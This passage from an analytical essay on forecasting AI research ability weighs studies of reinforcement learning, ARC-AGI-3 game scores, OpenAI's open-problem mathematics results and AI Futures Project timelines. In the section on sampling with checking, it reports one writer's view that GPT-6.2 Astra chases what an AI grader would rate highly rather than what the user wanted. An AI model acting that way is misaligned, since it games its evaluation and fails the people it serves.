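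Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. The programming tasks, where guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern. One exception was that training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did let it solve more problems, even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might achieve this too if models could interact with an environment over many turns.

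Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to *T* rounds of interaction. *T* matters for questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so an agent with one search per attempt can't look up the answer, however many attempts it gets.

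A model with seven billion parameters was trained on 200 search problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating worked examples. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the search tasks, each version could search for up to five rounds.

| Task | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
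| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved five problems that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. With one attempt, the base model scored slightly higher, at 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained agent overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

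Six problems are weak support for a general conclusion. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, three problems changed in each direction. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time also has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve the five "new" problems. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because on the dependent searches the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitating agent missed, and the reverse happened only once.

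The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made the base model's more successful strategies more likely and added hardly any new ones. Yue and colleagues think that training does much the same in mathematics, where it also made some correct solutions rarer. The mathematics row is not a retest of Yue and colleagues' finding, because Zhai and colleagues trained only on searches.

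The way training rewards answers also matters. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a whole group of answers if any one of them was right, so training pushed the model less toward a single safe approach. Its success rate over several attempts rose, and its accuracy on one attempt did not fall. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore come from the usual way of rewarding models rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

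For a forecaster, the difference between finding new solutions and making existing ones more likely is smaller than it sounds. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in 100,000 to one in 20, the model needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of success instead of about 230,000. The base model could have found the solution in principle, but few people would have paid for that many attempts. None of these studies measured whether a failure changes what a model tries next, so they don't show whether models can reframe a problem when they are stuck.

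### From under 1% to 100% on unfamiliar games

Any forecast has to account for how fast scores rose in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and later levels can add new rules. People can solve all the games. The score compares how many actions an agent takes with a human baseline, so trying actions at random earns little even if it eventually works.

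The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported scores under 1% for leading models when it launched the games in March 2026. The table gives later results for OpenAI's models, both with the foundation's standard test setup and with one that carries the model's reasoning over from each action to the next.

| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
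| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The May failures looked like fixation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared 160 recorded runs with the right strategy for each game. The models often mistook a game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions on that theory. In one run that amounted to a transfer test, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept its theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, named the right idea more often but kept switching between theories without acting on any of them.

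Four months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down the rules of each game as compact logical statements and planned with them. An agent that rarely found the right rules could hardly use so few actions. But the score counts only actions in the game, so the model may have tried and rejected many theories in its reasoning without lowering its score. It may also have started with the right theory in most games and had nothing to reframe.

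The test setup strongly affects the scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. Under the standard setup, the model scored 7.8% on the main test, although OpenAI says it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

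Both the model and the test setup (the "harness") contributed to GPT-6 Astra's score. Astra reached 62.7% without the harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with a similar one. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after publication, which is a reason not to rely on small differences. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes November figures from ARC Prize that show a similar gap of about 30 points.

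The comparison also suggests that a model's earlier reasoning did not mainly cause fixation on bad theories, because keeping that reasoning raised the model's score, at least in these games. But the benefit may have come from remembering the rules, which is useful whether or not the model ever changes its frame.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, was impressed by the result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects the model to do best where answers can be verified. The games meet that condition because a player learns at once whether a level is finished.

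### Results on 372 mathematics problems

OpenAI's mathematics results from October 2026 are harder to explain by familiarity, because the problems were open. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

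The results rule out the simplest version of the resampling explanation, in which people give a model the same problem thousands of times and keep the one good answer. But the model may have made many attempts in response to a single prompt before it produced a manuscript. Some of the problems may also have needed persistence or an unusual combination of known methods more than a new frame. Telling these cases apart would require looking at what the model tried before it succeeded.

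The total is also hard to extrapolate to more runs. The model got results on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. If it had that chance on every problem, twenty independent runs would yield results on about 86% of them. If it always succeeds on those 372 and never on the rest, more runs would add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and a second run on all 4,000 problems would help show where.

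### Is sampling with checking enough?

One view is that developers don't need models that reframe problems, because sampling with checking is enough for much of research. Programs can check proofs, measure the speed of code and run experiments on small models. In such work, an expensive search can still be worthwhile, and every new model that raises *p* makes it cheaper. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the main advance of 2025 as the "refinement loop", in which a system uses feedback to repeatedly improve its program for a task. Systems that combine reasoning with adaptation during the test continued to improve in 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% and can run offline.

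This view has a good record in mathematics and programming, but it is weaker on how to choose what to check. A frame includes the goal, and searching for the best score on a measure will not reveal that the measure is wrong. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it pursues what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's assessment of one model, but if it is right, a model can be very good at solving problems while still being poor at identifying which problem to solve.

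The main uncertainty is how much research depends on such choices. A researcher who spends a month making a program faster needs to choose the goal only once. Someone trying to find out why a drug fails in half of patients may have to reformulate the question repeatedly, and each experiment takes months, so making 2,302 attempts isn't feasible.

### What a fixation result would change in one forecast

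The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

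Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. The table shows this and three other inputs.

| Input | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher | Would a fixation result change it? |
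|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI | February 2027 (median) | Not the estimate itself |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Only how far the trend continues |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | Possibly, for the tasks that remain |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Most directly |

The speed-up is an estimate of how fast research is already going, so it includes any slowdown from today's models getting stuck. Subtracting that slowdown again would count it twice. The results would matter more for the trends, because companies probably automate the easiest tasks first. If the remaining tasks need more reframing, progress on them could be slower than the trends suggest.

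A test of fixation comes closest to measuring one input to capability forecasts, *research taste*, which is a researcher's skill at choosing and judging experiments. The LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this input can affect a forecast. The post divides it into two skills. One is predicting which small-scale gains will survive in a full-size model, which AI can learn by running the experiments. The other is judging whether a measure reflects what the researchers care about, which is much harder to check. AI that beats top experts arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve as fast as in the AI Futures Project's model, but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

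The slower rate is an assumption that a reframing test could help replace with data. A tester could give agents research projects in which the obvious measure is misleading, and record whether they replace that measure once results stop making sense. To inform a forecast, the test would have to cover several generations of models, because the forecast depends on how fast the skill improves. It would also need evidence that its scores predict success in research, which no published test of fixation has.

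How much the results should change a forecast also depends on the kind of fixation. If an agent gets stuck only because of failed attempts in its context, a developer can summarise or remove them, and the forecast should hardly change. The two settings that tripled OpenAI's score show how quickly such a change can improve results. If an agent misses the productive frame from a clean start, and again after a hint, that would be a better reason to forecast a later date.

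Critics of the forecast question other steps. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and leaves open whether AI would then master fields where data are slow to collect. A fixation result from such a field would be better evidence about that step than a result from programming. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments drove part of the acceleration. If so, some of the acceleration came from making more attempts, and extending it would require still more computing power.

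### Scores from small or older models

Many of the clearest signs of fixation come from small or older models, because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect them. Scores from these models are a poor guide to the limits of current ones. Wrong drafts, for example, did much less harm to the strongest models. The effect of training can also depend on size. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the benefit of reinforcement learning shrank over 16 attempts for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but held up for three models with seven to nine billion.

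The age of a result matters at least as much. A forecaster who had treated the May results on ARC-AGI-3 as a limit would have been wrong by September. Forecasters can safely use a test's results only if researchers repeat the test on each new model, with harder problems as the models improve.
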